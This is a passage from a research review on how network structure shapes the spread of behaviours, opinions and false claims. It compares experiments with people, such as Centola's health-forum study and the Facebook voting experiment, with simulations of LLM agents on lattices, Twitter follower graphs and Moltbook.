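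Everyone in these groups had the same number of links, so the experiment could not test whether fewer confederates are needed when they are at hubs. Kearns, Judd and colleagues come closer in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*. They had 36 people choose between red and blue on networks with a few hubs, and paid them only if everyone agreed within a minute. The 6, 9 or 14 people with the most links earned more if the group chose one colour, and everyone else earned more if it chose the other. The group reached unanimity in 24 of 27 games, always on the colour that the well-connected minority preferred. Unlike committed agents, these people could change their choice, and the researchers never tested a minority made up of people with few links. The games therefore show that a minority at the hubs can prevail among people, but not how much its position helped.

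## Clustered and random networks in experiments with people and with agents

The networks that Passaro and colleagues compared differed in how many links their agents had, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of clustering. Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, avoided this problem by giving every human participant the same number of contacts. In some networks those contacts tended to be linked to one another, while in others they mostly weren't. The experiment tracked the spread of a health-related behaviour rather than a false claim.

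### A health forum in twelve online networks

Centola recruited 1,528 people through health websites. Each person created an anonymous profile and received a set of "health buddies", six in four trials and eight in the other two. People could not contact their buddies, but they got an email whenever one of them registered for an online health forum. Nobody outside the experiment could use the forum, so these emails were the only encouragement to join.

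Each of the six trials used two networks of equal size, each with 98 to 144 people. One was a clustered lattice. Centola made the other by randomly rewiring the lattice, which left everyone with the same number of buddies but removed most of the links among those buddies. People were randomly assigned to one of the two networks. One seed in each network sent the first emails, and Centola tracked registrations for three weeks.

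On average, 53.8% of the people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.3% in the random ones. Registrations were more than four times as fast in the clustered networks, at about one an hour compared with one every 4.3 hours. Degree, density and spectral radius were the same for both networks in a pair, so none of them can predict the difference. Path length incorrectly predicts better spread in the random networks, because the clustered networks had larger diameters.

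Clustering helped because people were significantly more likely to register after a second email about a buddy registering than after only one. A third email had a smaller but still significant effect. Centola found no significant effect from further emails, but few people received that many. Reinforcement also affected whether people returned to the forum. Less than 15% of those who registered after one email ever did, compared with over 30% after two and 40% after three.

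Still, one email was enough for some people. The seed could send only one to each of its buddies, so nobody would have registered if everyone had needed two. Registering also took little effort. Centola expects people to need more reinforcement for more demanding behaviours, such as dieting, and clustering to matter more for those behaviours. It is unclear whether accepting a false claim is closer to registering or to dieting.

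### Wide bridges and complex path length

The result fits the argument of Centola and Macy, described earlier, that a contagion requiring *a* adopting neighbours needs *a*(*a* + 1)/2 suitably placed links to pass between two neighbourhoods. They call such a set of links a bridge, and the number of links its width. On a ring where each agent has *z* links, half of them on either side, the widest bridge has *z*(*z* + 2)/8 links. The share of a bridge's links that could be moved elsewhere without breaking the ring is therefore

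R = 1 − 4a(a + 1)/[z(z + 2)].

With six links per agent, R is 0.5 if an agent needs two adopting neighbours and zero if it needs three. If it needs four, R is negative and the contagion cannot travel round the ring. The same is true for any number of links if an agent needs more than half of its neighbours to adopt. Random rewiring creates some distant connections, but they are rarely close enough together to form a wide bridge. Beyond a certain point, rewiring therefore destroys more usable bridges than it creates.

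Ordinary path length treats a single link as a connection, which assumes that one contact is enough for transmission. In *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*, Guilbeault and Centola (2021) propose a complex path length, which counts only steps across sufficiently wide bridges, and a complex centrality based on it. They report that these measures are significantly better at identifying the networks and people best suited to spreading a complex contagion.

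Short paths and high betweenness can be misleading when a contagion needs two sources to spread. In a network of two complete groups of five agents joined by one link, no two agents are more than three links apart. The agents at the ends of the joining link each have a betweenness of 20, and everyone else has zero. But the contagion can't get from one group to the other, because the agent at the far end of the link has only one neighbour in the first group.

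Complex path length is difficult to use in practice because calculating it requires knowing how many sources the contagion needs. The measure therefore depends on the agents as well as the network. For Baumann and Starnini's sharing agents, the number of sources needed varied with the post and with how many contacts an agent had, so the same network would need a different value for each post. None of the agent experiments covered so far used these measures.

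### Why rare early adopters can favour long links

In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues dispute the view that clustering generally helps threshold-based contagions spread. They start from the ring that Centola and Macy used, in which each of *n* nodes has four links and adopts once two of its neighbours have. They then replace the links to second-nearest nodes with random links, keeping the average degree at about four. If the threshold is strict, the contagion no longer reaches the whole network.

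Now suppose that a node with only one adopting neighbour adopts with a small probability *q* in each round. The contagion then spreads in two stages:

1. These rare adoptions carry it slowly along the ring, leaving an unbroken run of adopters.
2. Once the run is long enough, two of its random links probably lead to the same distant node. That node adopts and can start a run of its own.

A run of L nodes has about 2L random links. As in the birthday problem, the chance that two of them share an endpoint grows with the square of L, so a shared endpoint becomes likely once the run reaches about √n nodes, or 100 in a network of 10,000. Eckles and colleagues prove that, for very large networks, the contagion spreads faster with the random links than on the original ring if *q* is well above 1/√n. In simulations with 1,000 nodes, reported in an earlier version of their paper, the turning point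 was a probability of 0.0074.

They also simulated contagions on real social networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from 40 American colleges on Facebook. A node adopted with certainty once two neighbours had, and with a probability *q* of 0.05 per round when only one had. Rewiring 10% of the links at random shortened the average time to reach 90% of the network in all five datasets. Adding random links also sped up the spread more than adding the same number of links between people who shared a contact. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more links at random sped it up more than adding 25% more local ones. Rewiring still helped when *q* was 0.001, and when the threshold was half of a node's neighbours instead of two.

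This seems to conflict with Centola's experiment, where some people registered after one email. One possible reason is that the simulations give a node with one adopting neighbour a new chance to adopt in every round, so almost everyone adopts eventually and the network affects only how long it takes. Centola's participants got one email for each buddy who registered. Those who ignored it heard nothing more until another buddy registered, which was less likely in a random network. Another possible reason is that the experimental networks were small, whereas the proof concerns very large ones.

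The result also depends on adopters rarely dropping out. In Centola and Macy's test with noise, an early adopter was likely to drop out before it could help persuade anyone else, and Eckles and colleagues agree that noise doesn't make long links helpful in that case. The proof by Eckles and colleagues allows adopters to drop out only with a probability far below 1/√n per round.

Higher thresholds require more noise. If a node needs θ adopting neighbours, the proof requires *q* to be well above n^(−1/θ). For 10,000 nodes, that bound is 0.01 when θ is 2, 0.1 when θ is 4 and 0.4 when θ is 10. An agent that adopts 40% of the time after hearing from one neighbour in ten hardly has a threshold of ten, so the theorem is of little use for agents that follow only large majorities.

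### Peer pressure on networks of equal degree

The agents that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested in 2025 mostly followed large majorities. Their response was S-shaped, and it was steepest when disagreement was above 70% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and at 40–50% for GPT-4o-mini.

The thresholds behind these summary figures vary widely between questions. On questions about their values, Gemini agents that had answered yes switched half the time when 85% of their peers disagreed, compared with 63% on questions about attitudes. For switches from no to yes, the thresholds were 63% for values and 93% for attitudes. Agents also switched from yes to no more easily on mandatory vaccination than on green energy. The GPT-4o-mini figure comes only from questions about the economic side of green energy.

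In eight of the ten networks the researchers compared, every agent has 19 links, so the spectral radius is also 19. It therefore can't explain why these networks differed so much when 80% of the agents started with yes. Two designs with high betweenness were the slowest, averaging more than 14 rounds in the runs that reached unanimity.

The lattice was the fastest, averaging 4.8 rounds. Its clustering is 0.73, compared with 0.01 to 0.18 in the four designs with short paths. This looks like Centola's result, although Mehdizadeh and Hilbert report the figure of 19 links only for the other eight designs. But more clustering did not always help, since the network with the highest clustering never reached unanimity.

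The 95% threshold for switching from no to yes on this question suggests an explanation. With 19 links per agent and a clustering of 0.98, the most clustered network must be close to five complete groups of 20. In such a group, an agent saying no switches only if at most one of its neighbours also says no, so the whole group converts only if it starts with at most two agents saying no. The network started with 20 such agents, an average of four per group, so at least one group could not convert.

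In a lattice, neighbourhoods overlap instead of forming separate groups. Suppose one stretch happens to become unanimous for yes. An agent at its edge has about half of its neighbours inside the stretch, where all say yes, and half outside, where 80% do, so it sees about 90% agreement. That is a little below the point at which half of the agents switch, but some switch earlier, and each switch extends the stretch. This would match the researchers' description of the lattice as removing the minority. Complex contagions spread well on rings through the same kind of local advance. Clustering measures how many of an agent's neighbours are linked to one another, but not whether those groups overlap.

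### Would such agents behave like Centola's participants?

A false claim usually starts with a few agents. If agents adopt it only after more than half of their neighbours have, no arrangement of the links can help it spread much further. Suppose every agent has *d* links and adopts once *a* of its neighbours have. Each new adoption removes at least *a* of the links between adopters and non-adopters and adds at most *d* − *a*, so if *a* is more than half of *d*, the number of these links falls by at least 2*a* − *d*. A group of *S* initial adopters starts with at most *dS* such links, so at most *dS*/(2*a* − *d*) other agents can adopt before the cascade stops.

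With ten links per agent and a threshold of 70%, there can be at most 2.5 new adopters for every seed. Filling a network of 100 agents would therefore take at least 29 seeds, whether the network is clustered or random, and a single seed would persuade nobody. Gemini agents that strictly followed such a threshold would behave quite differently from Centola's participants, among whom one seed was enough to reach over half of a clustered network.

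A GPT-4o-mini agent with six links and a threshold of 40–50% adopts only after three neighbours have. On a ring, the contagion can then advance from three adjacent seeds, but there are no spare links (R is zero), so moving a single link can stop it in that direction. With 20 links and a threshold of 40%, about a third of the links could be moved before it stopped. The contagion should therefore also spread better among these agents on clustered networks, but only if several seeds start next to one another, because one seed among six neighbours is far below the threshold.

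A real agent's chance of switching follows a curve instead of jumping at a strict threshold, so a few agents will switch under weak pressure. Whether this gives long links an advantage depends on whether early switches last and whether agents get repeated chances to switch. In the experiment by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, an agent that switched early would face almost unanimous disagreement the next time it reconsidered, and would probably switch back. That resembles the reversible model of Centola and Macy, in which long links remain a disadvantage. Baumann and Starnini's agents could not take back a share, but they reconsidered a post only when another contact shared it. They therefore lacked the repeated chances that long links need in the model of Eckles and colleagues.

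The prompts may matter as much as the thresholds. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's prompts gave the percentage of peers on each side, so every peer who hadn't switched counted against the new opinion. Centola's participants, by contrast, heard only from buddies who had registered. Centola and Macy point out that a fractional threshold assumes that non-adopters exert influence too, whereas a numerical one ignores them. An agent that receives only messages repeating a false claim might need far fewer of them than these percentages suggest. Arguments could lower the number further, as in *NetSafe*, where a single attacker that gave reasons often persuaded its neighbours.

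### Memory and conventions among 16 agents

Clustering can also keep a population divided. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, had 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents play the naming game with ten letters in place of the two words used by Passaro and colleagues. The agents remembered their last two, five or ten games. In all eight networks, every agent had three links. The researchers call four of the networks decentralized, meaning they have short paths and little clustering, and the other four centralized, meaning they have longer paths and usually more clustering. They ran each combination of network and memory 18 times, with 1,600 games per run.

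| | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|
| Final share of successful games, memory of 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Final share of successful games, memory of 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% |
| Games before the population settled, memory of 2 | 419 | 926 |
| Games before the population settled, memory of 10 | 615 | 190 |

Longer memory slowed settling in the decentralized networks but made it almost five times as fast in the centralized ones. Centralization therefore can't predict which network settles first unless the agents' memory length is also known. Degree, density and spectral radius can't predict it either, because they are the same in all eight networks.

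The researchers counted a population as settled once the number of letters in use stayed close to its final average, even if that average was well above one. A settled population had therefore not necessarily agreed on a single letter. The centralized networks kept more letters in use at every memory length, and longer memory increased the number in both types of network. With a memory of ten, the centralized networks soon reached local agreements and then stayed divided.

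The size of the memory relative to the number of partners may explain the reversal. An agent with three partners and a memory of two games can't remember a game with each partner. A memory of ten covers about three games with each. In a clustered neighbourhood, where partners also play one another, those games mostly point to the same letter, and the agents soon settle on it. In a decentralized network, the partners have less contact with one another, so a longer memory preserves more conflicting evidence. This is close to the researchers' explanation, but they did not vary clustering separately from path length, so either could be responsible.

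The experiment also separates betweenness from degree, which the networks of Passaro and colleagues could not do. In each of the eight networks, agents with higher betweenness matched their partners less often. With a memory of ten, a 0.1 increase in betweenness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a success rate about 7 points lower. Agents in more clustered positions did better. An agent that connects two groups probably receives conflicting evidence from them. The success rate measures coordination, though, and an agent that often fails to match its partners could still carry a claim from one group to the other.

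To check whether the choice of model mattered, the researchers gave 240 of the recorded memories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94%. This suggests that individual decisions don't depend much on the model, but the researchers did not rerun whole populations with them.

Clustered networks spread the behaviour further in Centola's experiment but preserved differences between groups in the naming game. These findings are compatible because Centola's participants had only one forum to join, and people who hadn't joined were not promoting an alternative. In the naming game, each group can settle on its own letter and then reinforce it. A false claim often competes with a true one, so clustering might both help it become established in one neighbourhood and keep it from taking over the next. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert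 leave open whether their results apply to factual claims, where some answers have better support than others, unlike the letters in the game.

### False news and the missing test

*Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to study false content. About 300 GPT-3.5 agents with random personalities were asked whether they would pass on fake political news, which started with the best-connected agent. The study compared three types of network, all with a mean degree of about 12. Clustering was 0.04 in the random network and 0.60 in the "high brokerage" network, which consists of tight groups with few links between them. News spread fastest in the third type, which had large hubs, and slowest in the high brokerage network.

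This is the opposite of Centola's result, but the design made it likely. The prompt did not tell agents how many of their contacts had shared the story, so a second or third sharer could not make it more convincing. In that case, links within a group mostly bring the story to agents that already have it. The networks also differed in path length and in how unequal their degrees were, so clustering was not the only possible cause of the result.

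None of the agent experiments covered so far varies clustering while holding every agent's degree fixed and using claims known to be false. Researchers could do this by repeating Centola's design with agents. For example, they could seed a false claim among 128 agents with six links each, once in a clustered lattice and once in a rewired version of it. If one message is enough to convince an agent, the claim should spread faster in the rewired network. If agents need to hear it from two or three neighbours, it should spread further in the lattice, provided that enough neighbouring agents start with it. If they need to hear it from five of their six neighbours, it should hardly spread in either network. Researchers would also have to run the experiment with and without messages from neighbours who reject the claim, because Centola's participants never received a message from a buddy who had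 decided against joining the forum.

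## Persuasion on follower graphs taken from Twitter

Centola designed networks that differed in one property, but real networks usually differ in several at once. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed agents on five follower graphs taken from Twitter. On the densest graph, a lone persuader was less effective, but the first of two opposed persuaders was more effective. The agents discussed contested policies, such as a tax on carbon emissions, so the study concerns persuasion rather than the spread of claims known to be false.

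### The graphs and the stance score

The graphs are ego networks, each consisting of accounts connected to one Twitter user. The researchers kept the links and discarded the names and tweets.

| Graph | Agents | Links | Density | Accounts followed per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 18 | 67 | 0.22 | 3.7 |
| G2 | 24 | 57 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| G3 | 30 | 565 | 0.65 | 18.8 |
| G4 | 36 | 173 | 0.14 | 4.8 |
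| G5 | 42 | 441 | 0.26 | 10.5 |

In every run, the most-followed agent argued for a policy statement. In half of the runs, a second persuader, placed relatively far from the first, argued against it. Both persuaders were committed agents. In each of ten rounds, the persuaders acted first, and the other agents then read a feed and could post, comment, repost, like, or follow and unfollow accounts. There were 4,400 runs in total, covering 55 statements and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), with two repeats of each setup.

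After each round, every agent except the persuaders answered a question with seven options, from "strongly disagree" (scored 0) to "strongly agree" (scored 1). The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each option and used the probability-weighted average of the scores as the agent's stance. For example, an agent that gives 60% to "somewhat agree" (5/6) and 40% to "neutral" (1/2) has a stance of 0.70. This measure picks up changes that agents don't state in their posts. Only 0.18% of the ordinary agents' messages announced a reversal of opinion, and 12.4% announced a softening.

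### Starting stances set from graph position

An agent's starting stance depended on how close it was to a persuader. The researchers measured this closeness with Personalized PageRank, a centrality score relative to a chosen node. In this measure, a walker starts at the persuader and moves at random along links in the direction that messages travel, with a 15% chance at each step of jumping back to the persuader. An agent's score is the share of time the walker spends at that agent.

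With one persuader, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the highest became a stance of 0.9 and the lowest 0.1. With two, they divided an agent's score for the first persuader by the sum of its two scores, so an agent with scores of 0.03 and 0.01 started with a stance of 0.75. They described this stance to the agent in words in its prompt.

The method gives each graph a repeatable distribution of starting opinions without a handwritten personality for every agent. But it also makes agents near a persuader start out agreeing with it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of position from the effect of starting opinion. The researchers acknowledge this and leave a test with random or uniform starting opinions to future work.

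The wording of the prompts may also have inflated stances in the runs with one persuader. The prompt described agents with a stance below 0.3 as having no strong opinion, but a neutral answer to the seven-option question scores 0.5. If the assigned stance counts as the starting point, an agent assigned 0.1 would seem to gain 0.4 just by answering as its prompt described it. The main text suggests that the description changed with each new measurement. In that case, the next prompt would describe an agent at 0.5 as somewhat agreeing, an answer that scores 0.83, and the one after that would describe it as strongly agreeing. Stances could then climb without any persuasion. The descriptions used with two persuaders match the scoring, so they avoid this problem. The researchers did not include runs without a persuader, which would have shown whether stances rise on their own.

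### The reversal of the density effect

The table shows the percentage of agents whose stance rose by at least 0.10 over the ten rounds. A rise means the agent moved towards the persuader, or towards the first persuader when there were two. The "sparser" columns show averages over the other four graphs.

| Model | One persuader, densest graph | One persuader, sparser graphs | Two persuaders, densest graph | Two persuaders, sparser graphs |
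|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 83 | 64 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 70 | 49 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 69 | 68 | 55 |

The reversal occurred with all four models. The researchers suggest that other agents' messages drown out a lone persuader in a dense graph, whereas with two persuaders the dense links reinforce whichever side is ahead. The first explanation is plausible because a feed held at most ten posts, each with some of its replies, and in the densest graph the persuader competed for those places with about 18 other accounts that an agent followed. The second explanation is incomplete. Reinforcement would also help the second persuader whenever that one led, so it doesn't explain why more agents moved towards the first.

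The agents' starting stances could also have caused the reversal. With one persuader, nearly all agents in the densest graph began by somewhat or strongly agreeing, and an agent that starts above 0.90 cannot rise by another 0.10. With two persuaders, almost every agent in a dense graph is close to both, so most probably started near 0.5 and had room to rise. Agents that then drifted towards a favourable model prior would count as moving towards the first persuader. Before any discussion, both GPT models leaned towards disagreement on only one of the 11 topics, cultural norms.

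Neither explanation has been tested directly. Comparing agents with the same starting stance across graphs would remove the difference in how far their stances can rise.

Any evidence that density caused the reversal comes from one dense graph. The next densest has a density of only 0.26, and the published figures average the four sparser graphs, so they don't show whether density ranks those four correctly. The researchers also note that density doesn't vary independently of clustering and other properties in their graphs, so any of these could be responsible. The structure label doesn't help identify the cause, because all five graphs are Twitter ego networks.

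The graphs also differed less in what agents could read than their densities suggest. A post from an account that an agent didn't follow had a 30% chance of qualifying for its feed. On average, about 37% of other agents' posts could therefore qualify in the sparsest graph (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30) and 75% in the densest, a twofold difference, although the densities differ more than sixfold. Agents could also add and remove links during a run, so these densities describe only the starting networks.

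Mehdizadeh and Hilbert had already found that the same complete network could preserve or eliminate a minority, depending on which opinion the minority held. If the reversal on the Twitter graphs is real, the effect of density also depends on whether any agent argues for the other side.

### The model prior under competition

The researchers measured each model's prior by asking the seven-option question without a network, a persona or any messages. With one persuader, the average stance on a topic generally moved away from this prior and towards the persuader. With two, it ended much closer to the prior. This resembles the drift that Yazici and colleagues observed, where groups reached agreement that depended little on their starting opinions. Opposing arguments may partly cancel out, leaving the prior as the main influence on the final stance.

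Agents that ended near the prior had not necessarily settled. With GPT-4o and two persuaders, 58% of agents started neutral and changed direction at least twice, about three times the share with one persuader. A count taken after the twelfth round might therefore differ from one taken after the tenth.

In a small additional test, the researchers reversed four of the policy statements but kept the graph and the persuaders' positions in it. With two persuaders, the average change in stance went from +0.043 to −0.085 for GPT-4o and from +0.093 to −0.141 for GPT-4.1. So the statement's content affected the direction of change even when every graph measure stayed the same.

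Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models*, also found that the choice of model mattered more than an agent's assigned role. In their study of true and false medical statements, they ran 48 agents on random and small-world networks. Replacing some copies of a general model with versions trained on specialist texts greatly changed how far the agents came to agree, but giving agents different social roles had little effect. A simple statistical model reproduced the level of agreement from each agent's current belief and the distribution of beliefs in the whole population, without information about which agents were neighbours. In networks this small, however, an agent's neighbours may often resemble the population.

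### Direct and relayed exposure

To separate the persuaders' own influence from that of agents who passed their content on, the researchers counted what each agent saw in each round. An exposure was direct if a persuader wrote the content. It was relayed if content that began with a persuader arrived through another agent that currently leaned towards that persuader's side. A regression then related these counts to the change in the agent's stance:

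change in stance = α + Σ β × (number of exposures of each kind).

With two persuaders, the coefficients β were as follows. Positive values mean movement towards the first persuader.

| Exposure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, first persuader | +0.0055 | +0.0042 | +0.0025 | +0.0031 |
| Direct, second persuader | −0.0069 | −0.0055 | −0.0037 | −0.0050 |
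| Relayed, first persuader | −0.0003 | +0.0004 | +0.0005 | +0.0002 |
| Relayed, second persuader | −0.0017 | −0.0022 | −0.0004 | −0.0053 |

These effects are tiny, but each agent had about 50 direct exposures to each side over ten rounds. The researchers calculate that these add up to a shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the first persuader and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the second. The two shifts largely cancel, as we would expect if stances end near the model prior. Relayed content from the second persuader's side adds up to a shift of only 0.015 to 0.053.

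For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relayed exposure to the second persuader's content had about as much effect as a direct one. The total effect of relayed content was at most 0.053, so agents running this model can have averaged only about ten relayed exposures each. Relaying therefore contributed less because it was rarer. It could matter more in a longer discussion or on a graph that leads to more reposting.

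These are associations, since the researchers did not assign exposures at random. An agent whose opinion is already changing may follow different accounts and so see different posts. The direct effects kept their signs after controls for agent, round, graph, topic and previous stance. But the second persuader's relayed effect lost statistical significance after controls for graph and topic, and regained it when the researchers also controlled for previous stance.

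With one persuader, no coefficient exceeded 0.0009 in either direction, and the signs changed with the controls. This is puzzling because most agents in the sparser graphs moved towards that persuader. The first few posts may have caused most of the movement. GPT-4o's stances did rise early and then level off, a pattern that a fixed effect per exposure would not capture. Another possible explanation is that the agents closest to the persuader saw the most posts but had the least room to rise. A third is the upward drift that the prompts may have caused. Whichever explanation is right, the number of messages an agent received from a lone persuader would have poorly predicted how far that agent moved.

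### Voting messages on Facebook

A large experiment on people found the opposite balance between direct and indirect influence. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly divided American adults who used Facebook on the day of the 2010 congressional elections into three groups. About 60 million saw a message encouraging them to vote, with a button to report having voted and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users.

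The message with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the one without them had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues estimated influence between friends by comparing friends of people who had seen the message with pictures to friends of people who had seen no message. Each close friend who received it raised a person's probability of voting by 0.224 percentage points. They defined close friends as the 20% of friendships with the most interaction on the site, about ten for the average user. They estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

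The total is larger because of the number of friends. A person was affected less when one friend saw the message than when they saw it themselves. Among the agents, too, relayed content usually had a smaller effect than direct content.

The total of 280,000 also depends on an assumption about how friends' influence adds up. Because 98% of users saw the message with pictures, someone with ten close friends had less than one chance in a thousand of having three or more who didn't see it. The data therefore mostly compare having ten friends who saw the message with having eight or nine. Multiplying by ten assumes that the first friend matters as much as the tenth, which is not true of a complex contagion. The direct effect is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.17 points.

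A follow-up during the 2012 presidential election supports the general result but suggests a smaller ratio of indirect to direct votes. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the experiment produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through close friends. It also separates the effect of the banner at the top of the page from that of news feed stories about friends who had voted. Having a close friend who was shown the banner made people more likely to vote, but having one who was eligible for the feed stories did not.

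In 2010, only close Facebook friends had a detectable effect on whether a user voted. The average user had 149 friends, and close friendships made up 7% of all friendships. A person's degree in the full Facebook network therefore mostly counts links with no detectable effect on voting. A graph measure would need to give more weight to close friendships, just as it would need to give more weight to the neighbours an agent trusts most.

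### Why the two outcomes are not on one scale

These figures are not evidence that friends influence people more than relays influence agents. The agent study measured shifts in a stance score, while Bond and colleagues measured whether people voted, and a shift of 0.05 in stance can't be converted into votes. The agent figures also add up the exposures of a typical agent, whereas the Facebook figures add up votes across millions of users and their friends.

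The indirect routes also differ. Relayed influence among the agents covers only content that a sympathetic agent passed on, while the Facebook estimate covers any effect of a friend seeing the message, such as through a conversation at home. The relayed effect among agents was clearest when two persuaders competed, whereas nobody on Facebook received an opposing message telling them not to vote.

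*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) is a closer comparison because it adapts the 2010 Facebook experiment to about 20,000 agents on a Twitter follower graph. The agents ran on three versions of GPT-4.1 and decided at the end whether to vote. The message naming other voters raised turnout by 3.9 points directly and 1.7 points through the network. The indirect effect was about 0.4 times the direct one, compared with 4.7 times in the Facebook experiment.

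This comparison is still inexact. The agents could see the message for up to 30 days instead of one, which may help explain why its direct effect was ten times as large as on Facebook. Shirani and Bayati attribute the weaker spread partly to the agents having no contact outside the simulated platform. The type of link may also have contributed. Each agent chose up to seven "close friends" from user numbers and short profiles, with no shared history. If these links worked more like ordinary Facebook friendships than close ones, we would also expect little indirect influence, based on the results for people.

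## Rumours on Twitter and posts on Moltbook

In the persuasion experiment, researchers copied the agents' starting follower links from Twitter. On an open platform, people choose whom to follow and agents choose which posts to answer, so an account may be well connected because its content has already spread. A correlation between an account's centrality and the reach of its posts is therefore weaker evidence that centrality increases reach than it would be in an experiment, where researchers set the account's position first.

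### True and false news on Twitter

*The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) examines about 126,000 cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. Each cascade began with a tweet that made a claim and grew as other users retweeted it. About three million people tweeted the claims more than 4.5 million times. The researchers classified the claims as true or false using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations, which agreed with one another in at least 95% of cases.

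The largest 1% of false cascades typically reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. False cascades also went deeper, where depth is the largest number of retweets between the original tweet and anyone who passed it on. No true cascade went beyond a depth of ten, but some false ones reached 19. True cascades took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten.

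Degree can't explain the difference, because people who spread false news had, on average, fewer followers and followed fewer accounts than people who spread true news. A falsehood was still 70% more likely to be retweeted after the researchers controlled for these and other features of the accounts. The gap also remained when they removed accounts that looked like bots. Fact-checkers tend to pick rumours that have already attracted attention, which could distort the comparison, but the pattern was similar in a second set of rumours that the six organisations had not checked.

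### Cascades of equal size

A cascade's size limits its depth and breadth, so a set of larger cascades will nearly always look deeper and broader too. In *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the same Twitter data and compared false cascades with true ones of equal size. Almost all of the structural differences disappeared. In another Twitter dataset, however, cascades of videos, pictures, news stories and petitions still differed in shape after the same matching.

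A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that each person who shares a claim causes a random number of others to share it, following a Poisson distribution with mean R. The probability of a particular tree of n sharers is then

R^(n − 1) × e^(−Rn) / (k₁! × k₂! × … × kₙ!),

where kᵢ is the number of people who shared the claim directly from person i. R appears only together with n, so it cancels out when we compare trees of the same size. A cascade of three people is either a chain, in which the second person passes the claim to the third, or a star, in which the first person passes it to both. The chain accounts for two thirds of such cascades whatever the value of R.

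Without matching, the same two claims would look different. With R = 0.5, the average cascade has two sharers and 9% of cascades reach a depth of three. With R = 0.9, the average cascade has ten sharers and 31% reach that depth. The second claim is only more likely to be shared at each step, but an observer might conclude that it spreads along a different kind of path.

This limits what we can predict from a cascade's shape. A detector that flags deep, branching cascades as false would mostly detect large ones, and a false cascade that has reached 100 people looks much like a true one of the same size. We can't use size as a predictor at the start because it is what we want to forecast.

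The finding is more encouraging for measures of the underlying network. If true and false claims spread by the same process and differ mainly in how readily people share them, a network that carries one kind well should also carry the other well. Shen and colleagues similarly found that denser graphs of agents passed on both right and wrong answers more effectively. But a network measure would have to be combined with an estimate of how shareable the claim is, since the network is the same for true and false claims.

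### A few accounts with most of the false news

The average spreader of false news had few followers, but that average does not describe the accounts that do most of the sharing. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of Fake News on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered American voters during the 2020 presidential election. Of these, 2,107 (0.3%) accounted for 80% of the fake news the group shared. These supersharers were well connected and reached 5.2% of the registered voters on the platform. They apparently retweeted mostly by hand.

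This is compatible with the earlier result about followers because the two studies measured different things. Vosoughi and colleagues checked whether individual claims were true, and counted an account as a spreader if it passed on one false rumour. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues looked at who repeatedly shared links to sites known for fake news. A supersharer is more like a committed agent at a hub, since it combines a good position in the network with constant repetition.

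DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) come closest to answering whether such accounts could have been picked out in advance from their position alone. In *Identifying and Characterizing Superspreaders of Low-Credibility Content on Twitter*, they ranked accounts using two months of data and calculated how much low-credibility content would have disappeared over the next eight months if the top-ranked accounts had been removed. Ranking by number of followers worked poorly, while two rankings based on past behaviour worked much better. One counted the retweets of an account's low-credibility posts. The other was modelled on the h-index for scientists, so an account scored 20 if 20 of its low-credibility posts had each received at least 20 retweets. Ten accounts were the source of more than a third of the low-credibility content in the later period.

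Past behaviour therefore predicted spread better than follower count did. But follower count is only the simplest measure of centrality, and the better predictors also depend on network structure. The number of retweets an account has received, for example, is its weighted degree in a network of past retweets. The useful distinction seems to be between links that could carry a falsehood and links that already have. A new account has no links of the second kind, so its followers may be the only evidence available.

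### Who answers whom on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened on 28 January 2026. Its users are AI agents, which can post, comment and vote. People set up the agents and may instruct them, but are meant only to watch what happens on the site.

Researchers usually turn this activity into a network by drawing a link from each commenter to the author it answers. The commenter has presumably read the post, so the post's content travelled in the opposite direction to the link. An agent that reads a post without commenting gets no link to its author, even if it repeats a false claim from the post elsewhere.

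Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, mapped the first week of activity and found 209,504 links among 22,021 agents. The median agent had five links, counting both directions, but the mean was 19 and one agent had 16,879, about 8% of all links in the network. Well-connected agents mostly linked to poorly connected ones, as in a star network, and the mean path length was only 2.39.

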